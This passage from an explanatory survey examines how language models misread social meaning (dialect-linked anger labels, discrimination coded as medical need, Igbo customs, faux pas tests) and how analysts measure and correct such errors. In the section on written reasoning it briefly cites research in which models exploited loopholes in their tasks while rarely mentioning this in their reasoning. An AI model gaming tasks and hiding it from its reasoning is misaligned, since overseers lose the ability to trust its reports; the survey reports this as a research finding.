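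The models also overcounted most themes, some more than others. ChatGPT found secular aspirations about three times as often as religious ones, compared with 1.2 times for the sociologists.

As an alternative, the researchers trained a small, separate model for each theme on the sociologists' codes. These models were 96.9% accurate and failed the F-test on only one of the 19 themes, about what would be expected by chance at the usual 5% level. The comparison is uneven because the small models were trained on several hundred coded interviews, while the language models were given four examples per theme. But Ashwin and colleagues argue that researchers need expert codes anyway to find out whether a language model is biased, so they may as well use those codes to train a model.

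These results come from models that are now outdated. The paper appeared online in *Sociological Methods & Research* in May 2025 and in the August 2026 issue. In that version, Ashwin and colleagues write that training a small model "may be preferable"; in the 2023 paper, they wrote "probably preferable". Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or a reply.

Later work suggests that the risk remains. *Benchmark Illusion* reports persistent disagreement even among frontier models, so choosing a model also means choosing a pattern of errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) audits three small open models and concludes that systematic distortion is a bigger danger than low accuracy, but cautions that its error rates may not apply to larger models.

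### Anger in a dialect

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) studied how models label emotions in tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. The researchers scored each tweet for features of African American Vernacular English, such as "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday"). Annotators then labelled the emotions in 875 tweets. For tweets with many features of the dialect, the reference labels came only from three African American annotators who speak it.

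SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly found anger in 25% of non-angry tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini's false-alarm rate for anger was 2.8 times as high on the dialect tweets, and it missed joy four times as often. These differences don't show in its averages over all emotions, where precision was 0.55 on the whole sample and 0.57 on the dialect tweets, and recall was 0.70 and 0.69.

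Profanity seems to be part of the explanation, since it influenced the models and the outside annotators more than it influenced speakers of the dialect.

Some of the difference could come from the labelling, because different people labelled the two kinds of tweet. The dialect speakers generally marked more anger than the other annotators, so strict labelling is unlikely to explain the false alarms. But they also marked more joy, which may explain some of the joy that GPT-4o mini "missed".

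Across all 2.7 million tweets in the study, models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). Without the labelled sample, a researcher could easily have taken this to mean that people there were angrier.

### Discrimination recorded as a medical need

Errors on a particular topic can also mainly affect one group, because some topics come up mostly for certain people. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models and settings on 150 accounts of unmet needs in a refugee camp. The models had to pick the main need from nine categories, such as food, medical treatment and "inclusivity", which covers discrimination.

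The researchers then looked more closely at 14 models that agreed well with the human coders. On the 19 accounts of discrimination, they rated seven models strong (more than 91% correct), one moderate and six weak (below 80%). These counts come from the results table, but in the text the researchers rate GPT-5.4, one of the seven, as only moderate.

Overall agreement was an unreliable guide to these ratings:

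| Model | Agreement with human coders (alpha) | Discrimination | Needs outside the listed categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.922 | Strong | Moderate |
| o4-mini | 0.899 | Weak | Moderate |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.876 | Weak | Moderate |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.853 | Strong | Moderate |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.838 | Strong | Weak |

With only 19 accounts, three answers can separate a strong rating from a weak one, so the ratings of individual models are uncertain. It is clearer that the weak models tended to record the service someone was denied instead of the discrimination. Suppose a clinic turns a family away because of their ethnicity. If a model codes their account as a medical need, the aid organisation may send more medicine to the clinic, which will go on turning the family away. The organisation's figures will also understate discrimination, so nobody is likely to investigate.

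This mistake barely lowers the study's summary score. The score gives half credit for naming a need that was important but not the main one, so a model that miscoded five accounts of discrimination in this way would lose less than 2 points out of 100.

No model was good at recognising needs outside the listed categories, such as heating or clothing, which belonged under "Other". If a model assigns such a request to the nearest listed category, analysts never learn that people asked for something the organisation had not thought of.

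These tests used invented accounts. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, wrote them in English from the researchers' outlines. The tests therefore can't show how often the models would misread real refugees, especially in translation. The study also comes mainly from KoboToolbox, which develops AI coding tools for humanitarian work.

### Local customs replaced by foreign ones

About 30 million people, mostly in southern Nigeria, speak Igbo. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, wrote 296 questions about Igbo customs, with native speakers checking each one. Eight models answered 59 of them in their own words, once with everything in English and twice with the question in Igbo. An Igbo linguist scored 1,415 answers and applied 13 labels, which fall into four rough groups:

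| What the label describes | Labels |
|---|---|
| Wrong or thin account of the culture | Western default; pan-African generalisation; ethnolinguistic substitution; shallow description |
| Invented or contradictory content | Hallucination; contradicts prompt |
| Failure to produce a usable answer | Model breakdown; repetition; nonsensical response; empty response; incomplete response; wrong language |
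| No error | Culturally accurate |

Ethnolinguistic substitution means replacing an Igbo practice with a Yoruba or Hausa one. The multiple-choice version of the test has distractors for this error and for the other labels in the first group. One question concerns a proverb about sharing resources first among the extended family and then within the nuclear family. In its Western distractor, each person should get an equal portion regardless of family hierarchy.

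Hallucination was more common than this kind of substitution, though. In English, it was the main label for 93% of the answers. The label reveals little about what the models got wrong, because it can cover almost any false statement about a custom. Uzor and colleagues also treated the first label the linguist entered as the main one, so the 93% figure leaves out any Western default entered second. As in Beesetty's study of mathematics errors, the order of the labels affects the result.

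Breaking the scores down by language helps separate problems with writing Igbo from cultural errors. When the questions were in Igbo, several models wrote much worse, and the smallest often broke down or repeated themselves. But for six of the eight models, cultural accuracy scores did not differ significantly between English and Igbo, mostly because they were already close to zero. Better Igbo would therefore not have fixed most of the cultural errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, and gave more accurate answers in Igbo.

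The researchers also had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the other seven models' answers. Its weighted kappa with the linguist was 0.83 for language quality, but only 0.11 for cultural accuracy and 0.10 for cultural richness. On a scale from 0 to 2, the linguist gave an average score of 0.05 for cultural accuracy, while Gemini gave 0.57.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The linguist gave every answer the same score for accuracy and richness, so the two low kappas reflect one set of human judgements. Nearly all of those scores were also 0, which lowers kappa, and the instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt. There was only one human rater, so we don't know whether another Igbo speaker would have been as strict. Still, only 26% of Gemini's own explanations were fully correct, so it probably lacked the knowledge to check the others. A team relying on Gemini to audit cultural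 errors would have seen fluent answers with passable scores.

### Breaking the errors down

An analyst can look for such differences as follows:

1. Decide which comparisons the results will be used for, and list the characteristics that matter to them. These usually include the speaker's group, dialect and language, and the topic.
2. Draw a random sample from each group and have experts label it without seeing the model's answers. The experts should know how people in that group speak.
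3. Count misses and false alarms separately for each group, and compare the model's measured rate with the experts'.
4. Give each case an error score of 1 if the model invented something, −1 if it missed something and 0 if it was right. Test whether the average score differs between groups. With several characteristics, use a regression and an F-test, as Ashwin and colleagues did.
5. Read the errors behind any difference, and check the items and translations first. When literal readings are more common in one language than another, as in PILAPS, the fault may lie in the test.

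In the loneliness example, the average error score is −0.1 in the first group and +0.1 in the second. An analyst with a hundred expert labels per group would almost certainly detect a difference that large. With the same accuracy, the analyst would need about 600 labels per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference a quarter as large. Finding no significant difference in a small sample is therefore poor evidence that the model treats both groups alike.

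Testing many labels and characteristics will also produce false alarms, in about one in twenty tests where no real difference exists, at the usual threshold. The test has to allow for speakers who contribute several remarks, because one unusual speaker can account for many errors.

### Correcting the estimates with expert labels

If the errors do differ, analysts can often still use the model's labels. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced design-based supervised learning, which uses a random sample of expert labels to correct estimates based on the full collection. It replaces the label of each document with

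corrected label = prediction + (r / p) × (expert label − prediction)

Here r is 1 if an expert labelled the document and 0 if not, and p is the probability that the document was chosen for the expert sample. Documents outside the sample keep their predictions. Within the sample, each error the experts find also represents errors in documents they did not label.

Suppose experts label 100 randomly chosen people from each group in the loneliness example, so p is 0.2. For simplicity, take the model's own label as the prediction. In the first group, the model counted 150 lonely people, and the experts should find about 10 of the 50 it missed. Each one they find adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the total, which raises it to about 200, or 40%. In the second group, they should find about 10 people the model wrongly counted as lonely. Each one subtracts 5, which lowers the total from 250 to about 200 and removes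 the false gap between the groups.

A real sample won't contain exactly 10 errors, so the corrected rate for each group would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With the 100 expert labels alone, the margin would be about 9 points, so the model's labels are useful even though they are biased.

In the full method, a second, smaller model learns to predict the expert label from the language model's label and other information about the document. The method splits the documents into parts and makes the predictions for each part with a model trained on the expert labels in the other parts. This keeps an expert's label from influencing the prediction it will be used to correct. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it in large samples.

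That is an advantage over the small models of Ashwin and colleagues, which give reliable estimates only if their remaining errors are unrelated to the characteristics being compared. The two approaches can also be combined, since a small model trained on expert codes can supply the predictions.

The guarantee has conditions:

- The researchers must know each document's probability of entering the expert sample, and it must be above zero. They can sample a small group more heavily, but they can't label only the cases that the model found difficult.
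- The whole collection must be available when they draw the sample. Labels from last year's interviews can't correct this year's.
- The expert labels must be accurate.
- The label must be the outcome that the researchers want to explain, such as whether someone expressed loneliness. The method corrects rates and relationships, and it does not produce reliable labels for individuals. In the example, a missed case in the expert sample gets a corrected label of 5 and an invented one gets −4.

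Egami and colleagues ran a simulation in which 95% confidence intervals based on uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common each category was in 17 real datasets. On an emotion dataset where the language model was 70% accurate, using 100 expert labels to correct the estimates raised the share of intervals containing the true value from 67% to 94%. The typical error was also about an eighth smaller than with the expert labels alone. On datasets where the model was less accurate, adding its labels reduced the error little or not at all.

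A hundred labels may be too few for more complicated comparisons. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested this method and a similar one and found that corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 labels.

Accurate expert labels are the hardest condition to meet when the subject is social meaning. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to samples that ordinary coders label in full and an expert reviews in part. The expert's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone, provided the coders' labels were informative.

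The expert has to label some randomly chosen cases on which the coders agree, just as a review of a panel of models should include some unanimous verdicts. Even then, the method can only recover the labels the expert would have given. If the expert hears an insult where speakers of the dialect hear banter, the corrected figures will include that mistake.

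## Finding out why the model failed

A guest says "it's a bit warm in here", and a model, asked what she means, answers that she is reporting the temperature. A codebook would call this a literal reading. That label describes the answer without explaining it, because at least six different faults could produce it:

| Possible cause | What went wrong | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model has not learned that guests hint at such things | Ask directly how a polite guest would get a window opened |
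| Failure to apply knowledge | It knows this but does not use it here | Remind it that guests often hint |
| Lost track of events | It missed her glance at the closed window | Supply a list of who did and saw what |
| Reluctance to commit | It finds a hint likelier but won't choose it | Ask which reading is more likely |
| Response habit | It gives this kind of answer whatever the story | Change the story so that the right answer changes |
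| Misread wording | It took "What does she mean?" to be about the sentence, not the speaker | Reword the question |

The remedy depends on why the model failed. A model that has never learned a custom needs the information, but if it avoids definite answers, asking a different question may be enough.

Most of these tests use controlled variants, which are copies of an item with one feature changed. One variant is seldom enough to identify why a model failed. For example, a reminder that guests drop hints would help both a model that lacked this knowledge and one that had it but failed to use it. To distinguish the two, an analyst also needs to ask the model directly about polite guests.

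### Variants that people can answer

Early claims about theory of mind in language models rested largely on stories in which a character is mistaken. In one, a bottle of beer is labeled "wine", and Mark, who has only read the label, believes the bottle contains wine. A model can get every such story right by always naming the false label.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) added versions of the mislabeled-container story in which the label is correct, the character can see through the container, or someone reliable tells the character the truth. The models of the time did worse on these versions, often giving the answer that fit the original story. The paper also used 44 stories about tactless remarks, half of them controls. For example, a guest's remark that he dislikes apple pie is a blunder if his hosts have just baked one, but harmless if they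 have baked a cheesecake. The best of 15 models did worse on this set than a program that always gives the most common answer.

A model's failure on a variant is good evidence only if people pass that variant. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave similarly altered stories to 757 people. In one story, Lucy puts a carton of juice in a transparent box and leaves, and Mia moves the juice to a glass-fronted cabinet. Lucy should see the juice as soon as she returns, but many people, like the models, expected her to look where she had left it. People also failed when the juice stood on the cupboard instead of in it. These alterations change what is visible as well as what Lucy believes, so a wrong answer might come from ignoring the glass.

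Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend studying models the way researchers study animals and young children, who also can't explain themselves reliably. Those researchers rule out rival explanations one at a time and combine several kinds of evidence.

### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

The main experiment by Strachan and colleagues is the clearest example of this approach, though its models are old. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's open model LLaMA2-70B between April and November 2023.

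A faux pas is a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten something. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no.

GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, hints, irony and stories about lies and misunderstandings, but did much worse than people on faux pas. GPT-3.5 got hardly any of the faux pas questions right. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, beat people on faux pas, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 runs. Going by accuracy, LLaMA2 was much better than GPT-4 at recognizing tactlessness.

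The wrong answers suggested a different explanation. Both GPT models recognised that Jill would be hurt. When they were wrong about whether Lisa knew, they nearly always said the story gave too little information to tell. They said the speaker did know in only 2 of 349 responses.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for the model's failure and reworded the question to distinguish between them. They asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, instead of asking whether she knew.

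| Hypothesis | What the model does | Expected response to the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of inference | Does not work out what the speaker knew | Cannot offer the right explanation |
| Buridan's ass | Thinks of several explanations but cannot rank them | Treats them as equally plausible |
| Hyperconservatism | Finds one explanation likelier but will not commit to it | Chooses "didn't know" |

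The name of the second hypothesis comes from the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay.

GPT-4 answered every reworded question correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly but still missed the faux pas in about 9% of items. These results support hyperconservatism as the explanation for the failures.

More generous scoring would not have revealed the cause. In the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, the researchers rescored the original answers, giving credit for any that mentioned "didn't know" as a possibility, and the scores barely rose. Some of the original answers even fit the Buridan's ass hypothesis, because they listed two explanations without preferring either. GPT-4's preference became clear only when the researchers asked a new question.

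The wording of the questions also caused some apparent errors. In one story, Alice tells Emma she is sorry about Emma's entry in a competition, then realises that Emma hasn't heard the result. The question "Did Alice realize that Emma hadn't heard?" was meant to be about the moment Alice spoke, but people and models sometimes answered yes because she realised it afterwards. The researchers accepted either answer. When asked whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have, many people also answered no because the speaker didn't know. They had understood the faux pas but took the question to be about blame.

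GPT-4's original answer may not have been an error. The story never states what Lisa knew, so "it is unclear" is literally true, but "probably not" would have been more informative and just as honest.

### Why LLaMA2 passed it

Every story in the original test contains a faux pas, so a model that always attributes ignorance gets a perfect score. GPT-4 could have gotten its perfect score on the reworded question this way. To check, Strachan and colleagues wrote three versions of six new stories, gave each version to about 50 people, and ran it 15 times on each model.

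In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. At a reunion ten years later, he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. The versions differ only in what she says to him:

- **Faux pas:** she describes an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes he isn't there.
- **Neutral:** she asks where the bar is.
- **Knowledge implied:** she asks whether he still writes poetry.

A respondent who uses the story should choose "didn't know" more often in the faux pas version than in the neutral one, and "knew" more often in the version where she asks about his poetry. People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did both. LLaMA2 chose "didn't know" more often in the faux pas version, but its answers to the other two versions did not differ significantly.

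By itself, that result is inconclusive. The researchers' Bayes factor of 0.56 means that the data were less than twice as likely if LLaMA2 treated the two versions alike as if it didn't. There is clearer evidence of a habit in the answers to another question, whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have. These are the shares who answered yes:

| Respondent | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
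|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA2 reported an improper remark in every version of every story, even when Amanda only wanted to find the bar. Its success on the original test is therefore little evidence that it understood the stories.

GPT-4 was cautious here too. It declined to choose in 42 of 90 neutral cases, while people declined in 28 of 303. Declining was reasonable in these cases because the question about the bar gives no evidence of what Amanda remembers. GPT-4 also declined in 17 of the 90 cases where her remark implied that she knew him, which is harder to defend.

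### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do in a particular situation. A child who knows the answer but is too shy to say it has competence but fails in performance. Strachan and colleagues interpret GPT-4's result as a failure of performance, because the model could identify the more likely explanation but committed to it only when the question asked for a comparison.

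A failure still counts even if the model has the underlying ability, because someone who asks a chatbot whether a friend meant to be rude sees only its performance. The distinction between ability and performance mainly affects how to fix the failure. Training GPT-4 on more stories about curtains would probably have helped less than changing how it expresses uncertainty.

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution came from training meant to stop it inventing facts. They didn't test this, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

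Another experiment from the same period also suggests that GPT-4's problem lay in how it answered. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) report testing GPT-4 in November 2023 on the adult version of the faux pas test. In pilot runs, the GPT models had tended to ramble and offer several possibilities, so they adjusted the prompt to prevent this. GPT-4 then came close to human accuracy, although it still used words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its responses. The stories, scoring and prompt all differed from those of Strachan and colleagues, so the prompt may not explain the different results. The scoring also awards points only for stories that contain a faux pas, which would favour a model with LLaMA2's habit.

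### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-version test on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest retest, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), studied models that write out reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. It used false-belief stories, stories about sarcasm and bluffing, and new stories based on the alterations that had made earlier models fail. The new stories were necessary because the published ones might have been in the training data.

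The reasoning models handled altered stories and prompts better. De Haan and colleagues think the models had become more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and had not acquired a new way of reasoning about minds. The study has no faux pas test, so it is unknown whether GPT-4's successors also avoid committing to an answer.

One belief-tracking benchmark builds variants into the test by giving a model credit for a scenario only if it answers every version of the question correctly. In 2023 the highest score was GPT-4's 12.3 out of 100. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports scores above 60 for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 87.5 for people. Inconsistent answers to equivalent questions have therefore become much less common, but they were still a problem for those models.

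### Supplying the norms

If a model fails because it lacks something, supplying it should help. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tests this with requests that are ambiguous unless the listener knows a norm. For example, someone serving drinks asks for "the mug" when one clean mug and two dirty ones are nearby. They presumably want the clean one, whereas someone washing up would want a dirty one.

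Twelve models answered 9,000 such questions under three conditions. In the first, they received a description of the scene. The second added a formal version of the description in computer code that listed every object and its properties, and the third also added a list of the relevant norms.

| Model | Description | With formal version | With norms as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3 2B | 27.5% | 46.7% | 60.7% |
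| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 45% | 44% | 71% |

Granite-3 2B, a very small model, rose from 28% to 61%. The formal version, which contained no norms, accounted for 19 of those 33 points, and the norms accounted for the other 14. This suggests that much of Granite's trouble was in extracting the facts from the description. GPT-4.1 had no such trouble and gained 40 points from the norms alone.

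Llama-3 3B's score fell 22 points with the formal version, then rose 15 when the norms were added. Comparing only its first score with its lower final score would wrongly suggest that the norms did harm, so the steps need to be measured separately. The study didn't test the norms with the plain description, which would show how much they help without the formal version.

Abrams and colleagues conclude that models have little knowledge of implicit norms but can follow norms they are given. Their evidence for the second claim is good, but the first doesn't follow, because GPT-4.1 has almost certainly learned that people serve drinks in clean mugs. The list of norms may have helped only by prompting the model to use what it had learned, or by showing which consideration the researchers had in mind. Asking each model about the norm without a scene would show whether it lacks the knowledge or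 fails to apply it. A prompt to "consider any social norms that apply", without naming them, would test whether a reminder is enough.

Some of the errors may also have been equally good readings of the scenes. When the researchers tested the original scenes on people, between 31% and 65% of responses, depending on the norm, picked only the expected object. Many others picked it along with something else. GPT-4.1, which scored 99.6%, agreed with the researchers' rules far more consistently than people did.

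### Supplying a record of events

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines why models fail on long stories about what characters know or want. A model might misread an event, lose track of how the situation changes, or draw the wrong conclusion about a character's mind from the right facts.

In this method, a model first translates the story into a starting situation and a list of simple actions, such as moving, opening or telling. A program then carries out the actions in order, rejects any that are impossible, such as taking something out of a closed container, and records the situation after each step. The model answers the question using this record. In an intermediate condition, the model receives the translated actions without the program's record.

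These are GPT-4o's results on two benchmarks:

| Condition | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Story only, reasoning step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| With translated actions | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| With checked record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Both steps helped, and the checked record brought GPT-4o to about human level. Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly penalise poor bookkeeping.

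In 13 of 40 inspected failures that remained when GPT-4o had the record, the record was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, the model had classed a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of a container, so the program would not let David open it. In the other 27, the record was right but the reasoning about beliefs or goals was wrong. For example, Karen opened a microwave, saw some chips and left them there, but the model concluded that she had been looking for chips.

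Two thirds of these failures were therefore reasoning errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 80%. This share doesn't apply to the errors GPT-4o makes with the story alone, because the record had already prevented most of those. With the record, GPT-4o failed about 12% of questions, so reasoning errors affected about 8% of all questions. With the story alone, it failed 39% of MMToM-QA questions and 58% of MuMa-ToM questions. If the record didn't change which reasoning errors it made, they account for only about a fifth of the story-only failures on MMToM-QA and a seventh on MuMa-ToM.

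This division may be too sharp, because the record includes who has seen each object and who has heard each remark. Working out who saw and heard what is arguably part of theory of mind, and for many belief questions it nearly reveals the answer. A record containing only the positions of people and objects would test bookkeeping better.

Breaking the MMToM-QA results down by question type shows that models had mainly been failing to work out what people wanted. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about goals, such as what Karen was looking for, doubled from 43% to 86%, while its accuracy on questions about beliefs rose only from 85% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 37 points on goals and nothing on beliefs.

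### Giving the model a theory

Another way to help a model is to tell it how to reason. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a summary of Grice's theory in the prompt and asked models to apply it. They also tried relevance theory, which holds that listeners look for an interpretation that is worth the effort of understanding it. They took their questions from the collection that includes the father in the noisy car, but left out those on humour and coherence.

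The researchers ran unusually good controls. Some of their prompts asked the models to apply real theories that have nothing to do with conversation, and others asked them to apply invented ones. In the invented "distance" theory, the meaning of a remark depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and listener are standing. These are the results for GPT-4o and for phi-4, a smaller open model:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | phi-4 |
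|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 84.2% | 78.1% |
| Think step by step | 87.7% | 77.5% |
| Grice, with summary | 94.0% | 87.7% |
| Relevance theory, with summary | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Grice, name only | 90.2% | 79.6% |
| Distance theory, with summary | 86.9% | 67.8% |
| Distance theory, name only | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Graph theory, name only | 84.0% | 73.3% |

Naming Grice helped no more than naming a made-up theory, so the small gain from his name is not evidence that the models were using his ideas. But in all six models, the better of the two real summaries helped more than any of the controls, so the content of the summaries must matter.

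Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the summary works, but suggest that it helps models recall relevant knowledge. A simpler possibility is that it works as a hint, because it includes the statement that a speaker who seems to break a rule of conversation must mean something beyond the literal words. On questions about implied meaning, that statement is nearly the answer, as was the most successful prompt in PILAPS. As a further control, researchers could give the model that one statement without the theory, and include remarks that people mean literally.

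The summary also seems to have introduced errors. On questions about deceit, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77% when answering directly and 66% with the summary, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82% to 72%. Reasoning step by step without a theory lowered their scores to 70% and 78%, so the theory accounts for only part of the fall. In one question, Henry switches off the television, picks up a textbook and tells his mother he has been reading. Grice's theory explains remarks that break a rule openly so that the listener will notice, but Henry hopes his mother won't notice. A small model that applies the theory mechanically might look for a hidden message to her. Larger models' scores on deceit mostly held steady or improved.

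Some errors persisted with every prompt. In one example, a new pupil does badly in an entrance exam, and a teacher tells the principal, "This one is really sharp." GPT-4o never chose the ironic reading, that the pupil isn't very clever. Sato and colleagues think that people might find this example hard too.

### What written reasoning can prove

Many models now write out their reasoning, which is a good source of hypotheses about the cause of an error. If a model writes that the guest never looked at the window, but in the story she did, it has probably lost track of events. An analyst can test this by telling the model what happened.

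But a model's written reasoning may include steps that did not produce the answer and leave out whatever did. De Haan and colleagues cite research in which models exploited loopholes in their tasks but rarely mentioned this in their reasoning. Some developers also show users only a summary of the reasoning. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, Claude's summaries were informative, but GPT-5's often left out most of the reasoning, so the researchers asked GPT-5 to explain its answers afterwards. An explanation given afterwards is newly written, so it shows that the model can justify its answer but is weaker evidence of how the model reached it.

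An analyst can learn more by changing a model's reasoning than by reading it. The analyst can switch the reasoning off, shorten it or alter one step, then see whether the answer changes. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than similar models without built-in reasoning. The reasoning models scored higher when the length of their reasoning was limited. At least some of that reasoning was therefore lowering their scores, which nobody could have established by reading it.

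### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also intervene in the model's internal processing. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, answer simple false-belief questions. In one example, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. To predict where Alice will go, a model has to use her outdated belief that the truck is on Elm Avenue.

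The researchers wrote matching questions that don't require reasoning about what anyone thinks. In one set, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. In another, a short computer program either copies a list, so the copy keeps the old values when the original changes, or gives the same list a second name, so any change appears under both names.

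They then looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in a text to another. They ran the model on two versions of a question, copied the output of a single head from one run into the other, and measured

effect of the head = preference for the predicted answer after copying − preference before copying

where the preference is the model's score for the answer that the copied signal should produce, minus its score for the original answer. A head with a large effect carries information that the answer depends on.

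In Qwen, one group of heads in the middle layers registered whether a belief, photograph or copy was out of date. A mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. The middle group was largely the same for belief, photograph and code questions. Individual heads' effects on belief questions correlated at 0.90 with their effects on code questions and at 0.76 with their effects on photograph questions. Signals taken from photograph questions changed the answers to belief questions about as strongly as signals from belief questions did. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On photograph questions, for example, signals from code questions had 23% of the effect of signals from photograph questions.

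This is stronger evidence than written reasoning, because the researchers changed the process and the answer changed with it. It shows that a model can answer a false-belief question correctly without using a mechanism specific to minds, though Sahin and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out such a mechanism. They used only three story templates, each with a single change and no nested beliefs, and they studied how the models answer simple questions, not why they fail harder ones. Interpreting hints and irony may depend on quite different processes. Internal evidence also has to be compared with behaviour, because a model can register what someone wants without acting on it, as some did in *They Infer What You Meant*.

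The photograph questions are useful even with closed models, whose internal activity outsiders can't inspect. If a model gives the wrong answer about where Alice will go, an analyst can ask it what an old photograph of the truck would show. A model that fails both questions probably has trouble keeping the old and new locations apart. If it fails only the one about Alice, it more likely has trouble working out what she saw or believes.
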